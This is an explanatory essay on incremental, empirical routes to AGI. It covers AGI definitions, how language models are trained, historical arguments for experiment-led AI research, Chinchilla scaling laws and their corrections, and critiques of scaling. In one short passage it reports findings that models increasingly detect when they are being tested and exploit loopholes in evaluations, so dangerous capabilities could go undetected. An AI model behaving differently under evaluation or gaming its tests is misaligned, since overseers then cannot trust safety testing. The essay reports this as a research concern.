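# Incremental, Experiment-Led Paths to AGI: What AI Researchers Agree On and Where They Differ

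## What an incremental, empirical path to AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, rather than one that does a single job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. On an incremental path to AGI, developers build a series of working systems, testing each one to find where it fails and using what they learn to design the next. The path is empirical because developers rely more on experiments than on prior theory to decide what to build next.

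Many AI researchers favour an incremental, empirical path to AGI, and the largest laboratories describe their own work this way. The share of researchers who agree is harder to establish because existing surveys address the question only indirectly. "Incremental" also covers several separate claims, and people who argue about the path often have different ideas of what AGI is.

### What counts as AGI

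OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic definition. The charter of OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make up "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. (Their report, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a curiosity: language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

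*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in psychological terms, as an AI with the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of current methods, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of them. The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, to divide cognition into ten areas worth 10% each. It leaves out physical skills and economic value. On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though newer models have overtaken both. Both GPT models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, which still matters for the argument about routes to AGI. A model without this ability would score at most 90%, even with full marks in every other area.

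Under this definition, exceptional ability in some areas cannot make up for a gap in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, concludes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not qualify, because the standard requires parity across the whole profile. It also finds the psychological definition ambiguous, because the definition leaves out autonomous action without making clear whether good performance on request is enough. OpenAI's definition explicitly includes autonomy.

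Definitions of AGI differ even within one laboratory. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues define AGI in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They treat this as one point on a continuum, and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things already. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. His proposed test, which the median human would fail, is to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did (reported in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, 2026).

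Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, would drop the term AGI altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people are not general, and seem so to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet a modern chess program beats him easily. The researchers sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can adapt to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new.

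Because of these differences, people who agree on every fact about a system could still disagree about whether the methods used to build it were sufficient. Suppose a system does most paid office work well but retains nothing from one week to the next. On OpenAI's definition it might count as AGI, and its builders could say that their methods had sufficed. Hendrycks and colleagues would still consider it incomplete. Goldfeder and colleagues would want to know how quickly it learns an unfamiliar task, however many jobs it already does.

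Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that in one survey, two descriptions of very capable machines produced median dates 69 years apart. But they also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. One person's forecast can also change without a change in definition. Hassabis says his definition of AGI has always been the same, yet in February 2026 he put AGI five to eight years away (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026), and later that year he expected it in two to three (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

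### How developers make a current model

Most of the dispute about routes to AGI concerns one family of methods, the one used to build current models. A current model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights, so programmers do not choose them by hand. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. The transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the parts of the input that matter most, such as earlier words that determine the meaning of a later one.

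Training a language model begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every "token", a word or piece of a word). The training program then compares this guess with the word that actually follows and computes an error, or loss. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word:

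loss = −ln(p)

The loss is about 0.69 if the network gave the right word a probability of one half, and about 2.30 if it gave one tenth. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct next word.

A pretrained network is good at continuing text. To get it to answer questions and follow instructions, developers fine-tune it, running much the same procedure on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such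 as whether a computer program passes its tests. Pretraining and fine-tuning teach a network to imitate examples, while reinforcement learning can also reward solutions that appear in no example.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. Hassabis told an audience in New Delhi that today's models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", Observer reported. A user can supply new information within a conversation, or a program around the model can store notes for it, but the network itself does not keep learning from its work, which explains those zeros for memory storage.

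Scaling means adding computing power, data or weights while keeping the basic design the same. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind break the recent growth into three factors. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Together these have let the computation in the largest training runs grow roughly fourfold a year. The third factor, better algorithms, is about three, because developers need about a third as much computation each year to reach the same performance. The three factors multiply to 11.25, which the researchers round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain.

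The algorithmic factor is a good example of incremental work, though it is not scaling in the strict sense, because the methods themselves change. Genewein and colleagues attribute these gains largely to many small changes that add up, more than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from the training stages after pretraining, and from letting models spend more computation on intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. A person who says that "scaling" will lead to AGI may mean the older approach, the newer one or both.

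### Three claims inside one word

People who call their approach incremental may mean that developers should build in steps, that they should release in steps, or that they can learn to make systems safe in steps. People often make these claims together, but none of them implies the others.

Building in steps is an engineering method in which developers use what they learn from each system to design the next. A company could do this for five generations of models without showing any of them to outsiders. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and when it is widely used. In some of the scenarios they review, most of the progress happens inside laboratories before the public sees any of it. Outsiders would then see a single jump, even though the engineers had worked incrementally.

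Releasing in steps is meant to prevent that jump. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that the company does this because "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He now thinks the company's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced, but he credits the episode with leading OpenAI to the strategy.

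On the incremental view, researchers learn to make AI systems safe in steps. They cannot finish the work of alignment, which is getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, before they have real systems to study. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company will need new alignment techniques as its models grow more powerful, and tests that reveal when current techniques are failing. It also says the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI's later statement, *Built for broad benefit*, adds that researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes.

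OpenAI is the company most closely associated with staged release, but Altman, its head, writes that iterative deployment is not its only safety strategy and that it also has to make the systems themselves safe. He expects periods when AI developers and governments will have to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment or safety problems before going further.

Someone might also agree that capabilities grow by trial and error, and that gradual release gives schools, firms and governments time to adapt, but still doubt that safety lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. A stronger system may be able to tell when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides some evidence for this worry. It finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities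 could go undetected before release. This does not refute the step-by-step approach to safety, since researchers discovered the behaviour by experiment. But the approach relies heavily on inferring that a product is safe because it passed a test, and this behaviour weakens that inference.

### Incremental does not mean scaling

Working step by step towards AGI is different from scaling up language models, although the best-known companies do both. LeCun's position illustrates the difference. Goldfeder and colleagues think the field has concentrated too heavily on models that generate text one token at a time. They favour systems built around a world model, an internal model of how a situation will change, which the system can use to plan. Such a model would predict compact descriptions of a scene rather than individual words or pixels.

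That is a different design, but the way of working is familiar. The group wants a measure of progress because it believes good measurement speeds up research. It also wants laboratories to try more varied designs. It even accepts the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. None of this requires a single leap or a proof before building starts.

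A developer could also scale without working incrementally, by spending its whole budget on one model a hundred times larger than the last and skipping every size in between.

Hassabis holds a position between LeCun's and that of the researchers who believe in scaling. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he said it remains to be seen whether existing ideas will be enough. If pushed, he would guess that AGI needs one or two more big innovations, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He is sure that large models will be a key component of the final system, and disagrees with LeCun on that point. His laboratory pursues both new ideas and larger models, and he says the two overlap because scaling up "also involves innovation".

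### The main positions

Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as someone who thinks current methods will be enough for AGI. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce their successors. They place Marcus among the most sceptical of those who think AGI needs new methods.

Other people object to the order or speed of the work. A theory-first approach requires a formal understanding or proof of safety before anyone builds a powerful system. Some researchers use theory without taking this approach. Genewein and colleagues, for example, use AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, as an upper limit on machine intelligence, but they do not ask developers to wait for a theory that covers real systems. David Dalrymple, a researcher who has promoted mathematical safety guarantees for AI, is closer to the theory-first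 view, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, was in its early years. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now call for an international halt to the development of more powerful systems.

The positions can overlap because some concern what to build and others concern when to build it. For example, someone may want development to stop because they expect scaling to work.

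| Position | The view in one line | Representative holders |
|---|---|---|
| Scale current methods | Larger and better-trained versions of today's models will reach AGI. | Dario Amodei |
| Add a few breakthroughs | Large models will be a key part of AGI, but one or two major advances are probably missing. | Demis Hassabis |
| Change the design | AGI, or a better goal, needs a different kind of system from today's language models. | Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus |
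| Settle the theory first | Formal understanding or proof of safety should come before a powerful system. | David Dalrymple; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in its early years |
| Slow or stop | Developers should hold back, or halt, work on more powerful systems. | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour a halt |

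## Why most AI research proceeds by experiment

Nobody has a theory of intelligence detailed enough to design an AI from. Without one, researchers can't work out in advance what will succeed, so they have to build something, watch how it behaves and change it. This argument for building AI in steps is older than current methods. People with very different machines in mind have made it, including some who thought their colleagues were building the wrong thing.

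### From child machines to simple robots

The mathematician Alan Turing met this difficulty in the paper that introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Turing (1950) doubted that a machine would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play well. But he was producing only about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty programmers might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away, so he wanted a quicker method.

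Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it. "We cannot expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt," he wrote. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another to see whether it did better. Turing compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

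Turing also expected a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, but still able to predict some of its behaviour. People who train neural networks today are in much the same position. Turing described teaching by reward and punishment, as in reinforcement learning, but thought the teacher would need other ways to communicate because rewards and punishments carry so little information.

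Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He did not know whether to begin with chess or with teaching a machine to understand English, and thought researchers should try both.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on two decades of AI research, much of it their own, to argue that computer science is an empirical discipline. They held back from calling it an experimental science because some of its methods do not fit a narrow idea of an experiment, but they still wrote that "each new program that is built is an experiment." They thought a single experiment could teach a great deal, because researchers can inspect a program and relate its structure to what it does.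 If a theorem-proving program gets lost among too many possible proofs, a few runs and a look at the code will reveal the flaw, so nobody has to build a hundred copies to be sure.

By their account, most of the ideas basic to AI had come from building things. Experience with ENIAC, an early electronic computer, led to the principle that a computer can store its program as data. Attempts to write intelligent programs led to list processing, a flexible way of organising information in memory. Turing's abstract model of a computer was the exception because it came from theory.

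Newell and Simon treated their central claim, the "physical symbol system hypothesis", as something to test. The hypothesis is that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols in the right way has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. They knew of no way to demonstrate this by logic alone, so the evidence had to come from working programs and from human psychology. Chess was one of their examples of progress. Early programs did well if they played legally and with some sign of purpose, later ones reached the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs.

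Today's leading systems are neural networks, unlike the symbol programs of the 1970s, but researchers still build, test and revise. They can learn less by inspecting a network, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a person can read the code of a theorem prover. They partly make up for this by running many experiments and comparing the results.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the symbol programs but kept the experimental method. In 1991 he argued that researchers who built separate pieces of intelligence and tested them in simplified worlds could fool themselves about how well the pieces would work together. He wanted to start with simple but complete robots that had to sense and move in ordinary rooms. One layer of control kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. Each layer had to work in the real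 world before his group added the next.

Brooks's plan addresses how to tell whether a machine that does well in the laboratory will do well outside it, a question Turing's plan leaves open. But neither plan shows that a series of improving machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence.

### Goertzel's claim about what most researchers think

Ben Goertzel applied the same reasoning to AGI in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), and claimed that most of the field agreed with him. He was in a good position to hear what AGI researchers thought. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), his exchange with the Singularity Institute's director, introduces him as chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of the AGI conference series.

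Goertzel used "Scary Idea" for the view that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. The view was common among researchers and supporters of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the institute, which had also helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail.

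Goertzel agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he did not accept that this was likely. The fear rested partly on the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves itself beyond human control. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, which would give researchers time to study weaker systems.

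Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists may later revise. Nobody knew how to turn everyday ideas of safety into a mathematically precise goal. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build.

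Goertzel's alternative had four steps. Researchers would build early-stage AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids. They would study how these systems think and behave ethically. They would then combine the results with conceptual work to develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Finally, humanity would decide collectively what to do next, and could build a superhuman AI, pause development because of the risks, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He thought theory and experiment should grow together, and that people would choose better once they had real systems to learn from.

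In the same post, Goertzel wrote that there was "wide and implicit agreement that something like the above path is sensible". He attributed this agreement to most AI researchers and futurists but cited no survey or other evidence. Elsewhere in the post he named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as people who had encountered the institute's arguments and not accepted the Scary Idea, but three people are weak evidence of what a whole field thinks. Rejecting the claim that disaster is likely also doesn't mean endorsing a plan to build AGI, and Goertzel himself cited Bostrom for the view that AGI is an "existential risk".

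The word "implicit" makes the claim harder to check, because a researcher who had never thought about whether theory or experiment should come first would still count as agreeing just by running experiments. Goertzel's impression has some value because he knew many of the people involved, but he was also defending his own project, so it is only weak evidence that most researchers agreed with him.

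The plan also has gaps. It relies on lessons from toddler-like systems still holding for much more capable ones, and the post does not explain how humanity would make its collective decision. Goertzel worried less about a hard takeoff than about malicious people misusing early systems or rushing to make them superhuman.

### Small runs before a large one

Developers of language models follow a more definite procedure than Goertzel's four steps, which do not specify how one experiment should shape the next. A very large model costs so much that a company can usually afford to train it only once, so developers first train many small models. They measure the loss of each one, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to their planned budget. Then they choose the settings that look best on the curve, train the large model and check whether it performs as predicted.

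Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this procedure to find which combination of model size and amount of training text gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power. With the same computing power, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (weights), and analysed the results in three ways.

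In one of the three approaches, the researchers chose nine computing budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. The smaller the model, the more text it could be trained on within the same budget. When they plotted loss against model size, the loss for each budget fell and then rose, and the lowest point marked the best size. The largest of the nine budgets was 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers extended the trend to a budget nearly 200 times larger, 5.76 × 10²³, which their company, DeepMind, had already used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The trend suggested that the best model for that budget would have 63 billion parameters and be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

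They then trained Chinchilla, a model close to that size with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat both Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from another group on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. As the small runs had indicated, a model a quarter of Gopher's size did better with the same training compute.

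In another of their analyses, Hoffmann and colleagues summarised all the runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss the formula predicts at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict real text perfectly. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

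The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the calculation is:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.183
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 0.311
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.311 ≈ 2.18

Multiplying both N and D by ten gives a model of Chinchilla's size. The size penalty falls by a factor of about 2.2 and the data penalty by about 1.9, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much of it. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right token rises from about 11% to about 14%. With unlimited parameters and text, it would reach only about 18%.

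A developer can also use the formula to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. At the best division, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more text. This happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are about equal, as the experiments suggest, model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with equal exponents, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for any budget. For Chinchilla it was about 20.

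This contradicted advice that much of the field was following. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make their models 5.5 times as large but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. According to Hoffmann's results, both should grow about 3.2-fold. Developers had trained most of the large models of the time on about 300 billion tokens, even though some had more than 500 billion parameters.

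Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group ran its experiments. Training normally adjusts the weights by smaller and smaller amounts as a run nears its planned end, and the final loss is lowest when this schedule matches the run's length. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. This made shorter training look less effective than it was, so extra text seemed less worthwhile as budgets grew. Many of the group's models were also very small.

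The mistake wasted a lot of computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Hoffmann's law was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computing power for models on the scale of GPT-2, and four times for those on the scale of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Better experiments did correct the error, as defenders of the empirical approach would expect, but for about two years some of the field's largest training runs had relied on a faulty measurement.

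Hoffmann's formula needed correcting too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because they had been rounded. Using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. Hoffmann's group confirmed that the software that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early. The new estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies both sets of constants to the same two models.

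| Constants | Parameters and tokens | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 7 billion, 140 billion | 1.690 | 0.183 | 0.311 | 2.18 |
| Published | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Re-estimated | 7 billion, 140 billion | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
| Re-estimated | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

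The published and refitted constants predict nearly the same losses but imply different ratios of training text to parameters. With the published constants, 1% more text would help Chinchilla about 1.6 times as much as 1% more parameters, so a developer would conclude that the model needed far more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. With their own constants, the two changes help almost equally and the best ratio is about 20, which matches both Chinchilla and the other two analyses by Hoffmann's group.

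The original paper had also overstated its precision. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that Hoffmann's group would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the range it gave for how model size should grow with budget. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the same chart with a more exact method and found a range more than forty times wider than the published one. The main finding, that parameters and training text should grow together, did not change.

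### What the formula leaves out

A scaling law predicts loss, which is an average over every token in a text. Developers care more about what a model can do, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. That is one reason to test Chinchilla on exam questions too. Nobody can use the equation to predict the loss at which a model will be able to debug a large program or plan a week's work, or whether it will deceive its users.

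The formula also assumes a supply of fresh text. Hoffmann's group trained on fewer tokens than their collection contained, so repetition was not a concern. But D counts repeated tokens the same as new ones, so the formula gives training on a book for the hundredth time the same value as training on a new book. In practice, a model trained too long on the same text can overfit, meaning it gets better on its training examples and worse on other text.

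*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula for a model's loss that includes a separate term for overfitting. The paper lists six ways loss should behave at the extremes, and finds that Hoffmann's formula violates five. For example, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss that rises without limit as a model shrinks towards nothing, but a model that has learned nothing can still guess, which gives a finite loss. In the paper's own tests, the new formula did better in 16 of 18 comparisons that extrapolated to more computing power or more data. Hoffmann's formula still works as a special case when text is plentiful and the model sees it once.

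Even the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. Better data can also lower the best ratio, according to work cited by Besiroglu's group.

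The formula covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later training and extra computation behind much recent progress. Extrapolating from it is also risky, because Hoffmann's group noticed a slight bend in their data. A straight line through the small runs may therefore overstate the best model size at very large compute budgets.

The formula is a good example of how experiment can guide engineering within limits that researchers can describe quite precisely, but it does not show that a lower loss leads to AGI.

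### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought researchers were wrong to assume that better programs bring general intelligence closer. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes his review of the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read paper of the 1960s. Dreyfus already saw signs of stagnation in language translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving, and he suggested that some of these problems might need "a different type of computer than any we have today".

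Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they see the field's whole history as "inching along a continuum" towards AI, and so treat even a trivial improvement to a program as an advance. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

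The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She found that people had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a first step. She agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum has always been common sense. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which she described a related mistake, assuming that whatever people find difficult is objectively difficult. Someone who makes both mistakes will see a machine win at chess, which people find hard, and conclude that machines will soon manage things people find easier, such as everyday understanding.

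Chess is the best example of this objection. Turing reported that many people thought chess would be a good place to start, and Newell and Simon counted the improvement of chess programs as progress towards intelligence. But a program that can beat Magnus Carlsen cannot hold a conversation or tidy a kitchen. The programs' improvement from beginner to champion was a very accurate measure of their strength at chess, but it showed little about their general intelligence.

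Newell and Simon gave a partial reply when they wrote that intelligence is "not an all-or-none matter" and pointed to a widening range of tasks as well as higher scores on each one. By that measure, language models are better evidence for a continuum than Deep Blue was, because a single network can translate, write code and answer exam questions.

This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. GPT-5 scored roughly twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. A smooth scaling law isn't a full answer either, because steady progress can still reach a limit. A monkey climbing a tree gains height steadily with effort, but only until it reaches the top.

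The objection weakens forecasts more than it weakens the experimental method. A researcher who says that a new model is halfway to AGI needs to know that there is one path and how long it is, but a researcher can build a system and find out where it fails without knowing either. Newell and Simon's theorem prover was useful because researchers could learn from its failure what to change next, whether or not theorem provers were a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus also drew on experiment in his own argument, since he pointed to programs that had stopped improving. Researchers did eventually improve translation and pattern recognition a great deal by experiment, largely with neural networks, which were a different kind of system from the ones he had criticised.

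### The trouble with measuring partial progress

Goertzel is confident in the step-by-step plan but has raised a related problem with it. He thinks general intelligence depends on abilities such as memory, perception and reasoning working closely together, so a system with most of the parts in place might perform poorly until the last ones are added. A narrow program built for a particular test could score much higher without being any closer to AGI. If he is right, test results could be a poor measure of a project's progress.

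This makes the plan in his 2010 post hard to carry out, because researchers need to compare one early-stage system with the next. It also makes it hard to decide which projects to fund. A group assembling a general system may have to ask investors for patience because it lacks the rising score that a group with a narrow program can show them.

Goertzel and other AGI researchers tried to agree on milestones at a workshop in Tennessee in 2009. The resulting paper, published by Sam Adams and colleagues in 2012, draws on developmental psychology to map the abilities that a human-level system would need. It also proposes scenarios for testing them, including learning unfamiliar video games, learning what a preschool child learns and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Because these scenarios are broad, they are harder to pass with a program built for one job. But the paper did more to describe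 the goal than to set out a single way of reaching it. Researchers could agree that a system ought to pass all the scenarios and still disagree about which to attempt first, or about what passing half of them would mean.

Most researchers rely on narrower benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, the test that Chinchilla did well on, is one. Benchmarks steer research because developers can compare two scores far more easily than they can judge general intelligence. When many groups compete on the same test, they tend to work on whatever raises the score. A higher score may reflect a real improvement in the underlying ability, but a model can also score higher because it saw the questions in training or because the scoring has a loophole.

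Researchers can reduce these problems by using private tests, checking results on several kinds of task, and looking for errors in the tests. Hoffmann's group checked several kinds of task by following a prediction about loss with exams and other tests, and Besiroglu's group showed the value of checking published numbers. Brooks would have added trials in ordinary surroundings.

None of these precautions shows how far away AGI is. Hoffmann's group could check their extrapolation by training Chinchilla and measuring the result. Nobody has an AGI against which to check a curve of partial progress, so researchers still have to judge which tests to include and how much weight to give each.

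## Whether scaling current methods is enough

No AGI exists yet to check forecasts against, so people judge current methods by past trends and by what today's models still do badly. Some researchers expect bigger training runs and gradual improvements to be enough. Others think large models will be part of an AGI but that one or two discoveries are still needed. Still others think language models are the wrong foundation. Several of the critics' predictions were contradicted by test results from 2026, but some of the defects they point to remain.

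### The case for scaling

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation are by far the most effective in the long run. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. During a single research project, computing power is roughly fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the task. A few years later, computing is far cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes one built on human knowledge.

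Chess was one of his examples. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with what they learned from playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks, which used even less human knowledge, later did better still. Computer-vision researchers used to tell their programs to look for edges and other hand-picked features, but now use networks that learn their own.

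These cases are good evidence that a method should be able to use more computing power, but weaker evidence that any particular method will reach AGI. All of them concern fairly narrow tasks, and in each, someone first had to find a method that could turn computing power into results. Someone can accept everything in the essay and still think language models need a successor.

Sutton is himself such a person. "Large language models are about mimicking people," he said on a podcast quoted in *LLMs suck at deep thinking part 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adding that he wants a machine that learns from what happens to it. He has also written to Gary Marcus, praising him for years of arguing that these models are limited. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes this as a reversal, but Sutton's 2019 essay never mentions large language models. He ends it by calling for agents "that can discover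 like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." Language models use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, but they start from text that people wrote.

The more direct argument for scaling is that it has kept working. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that if you "eyeball" the rate at which models have improved, it looks as though they will reach AGI by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he predicted that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues class him as a "scaling maximalist", meaning someone who expects more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scaling maximalists accept that algorithms will improve too, but think this matters much less than the added computing power.

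OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has gone further. Earlier in 2026 he said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. On 3 September, when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra, he ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", all familiar kinds of work. The company has since announced a newer flagship in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

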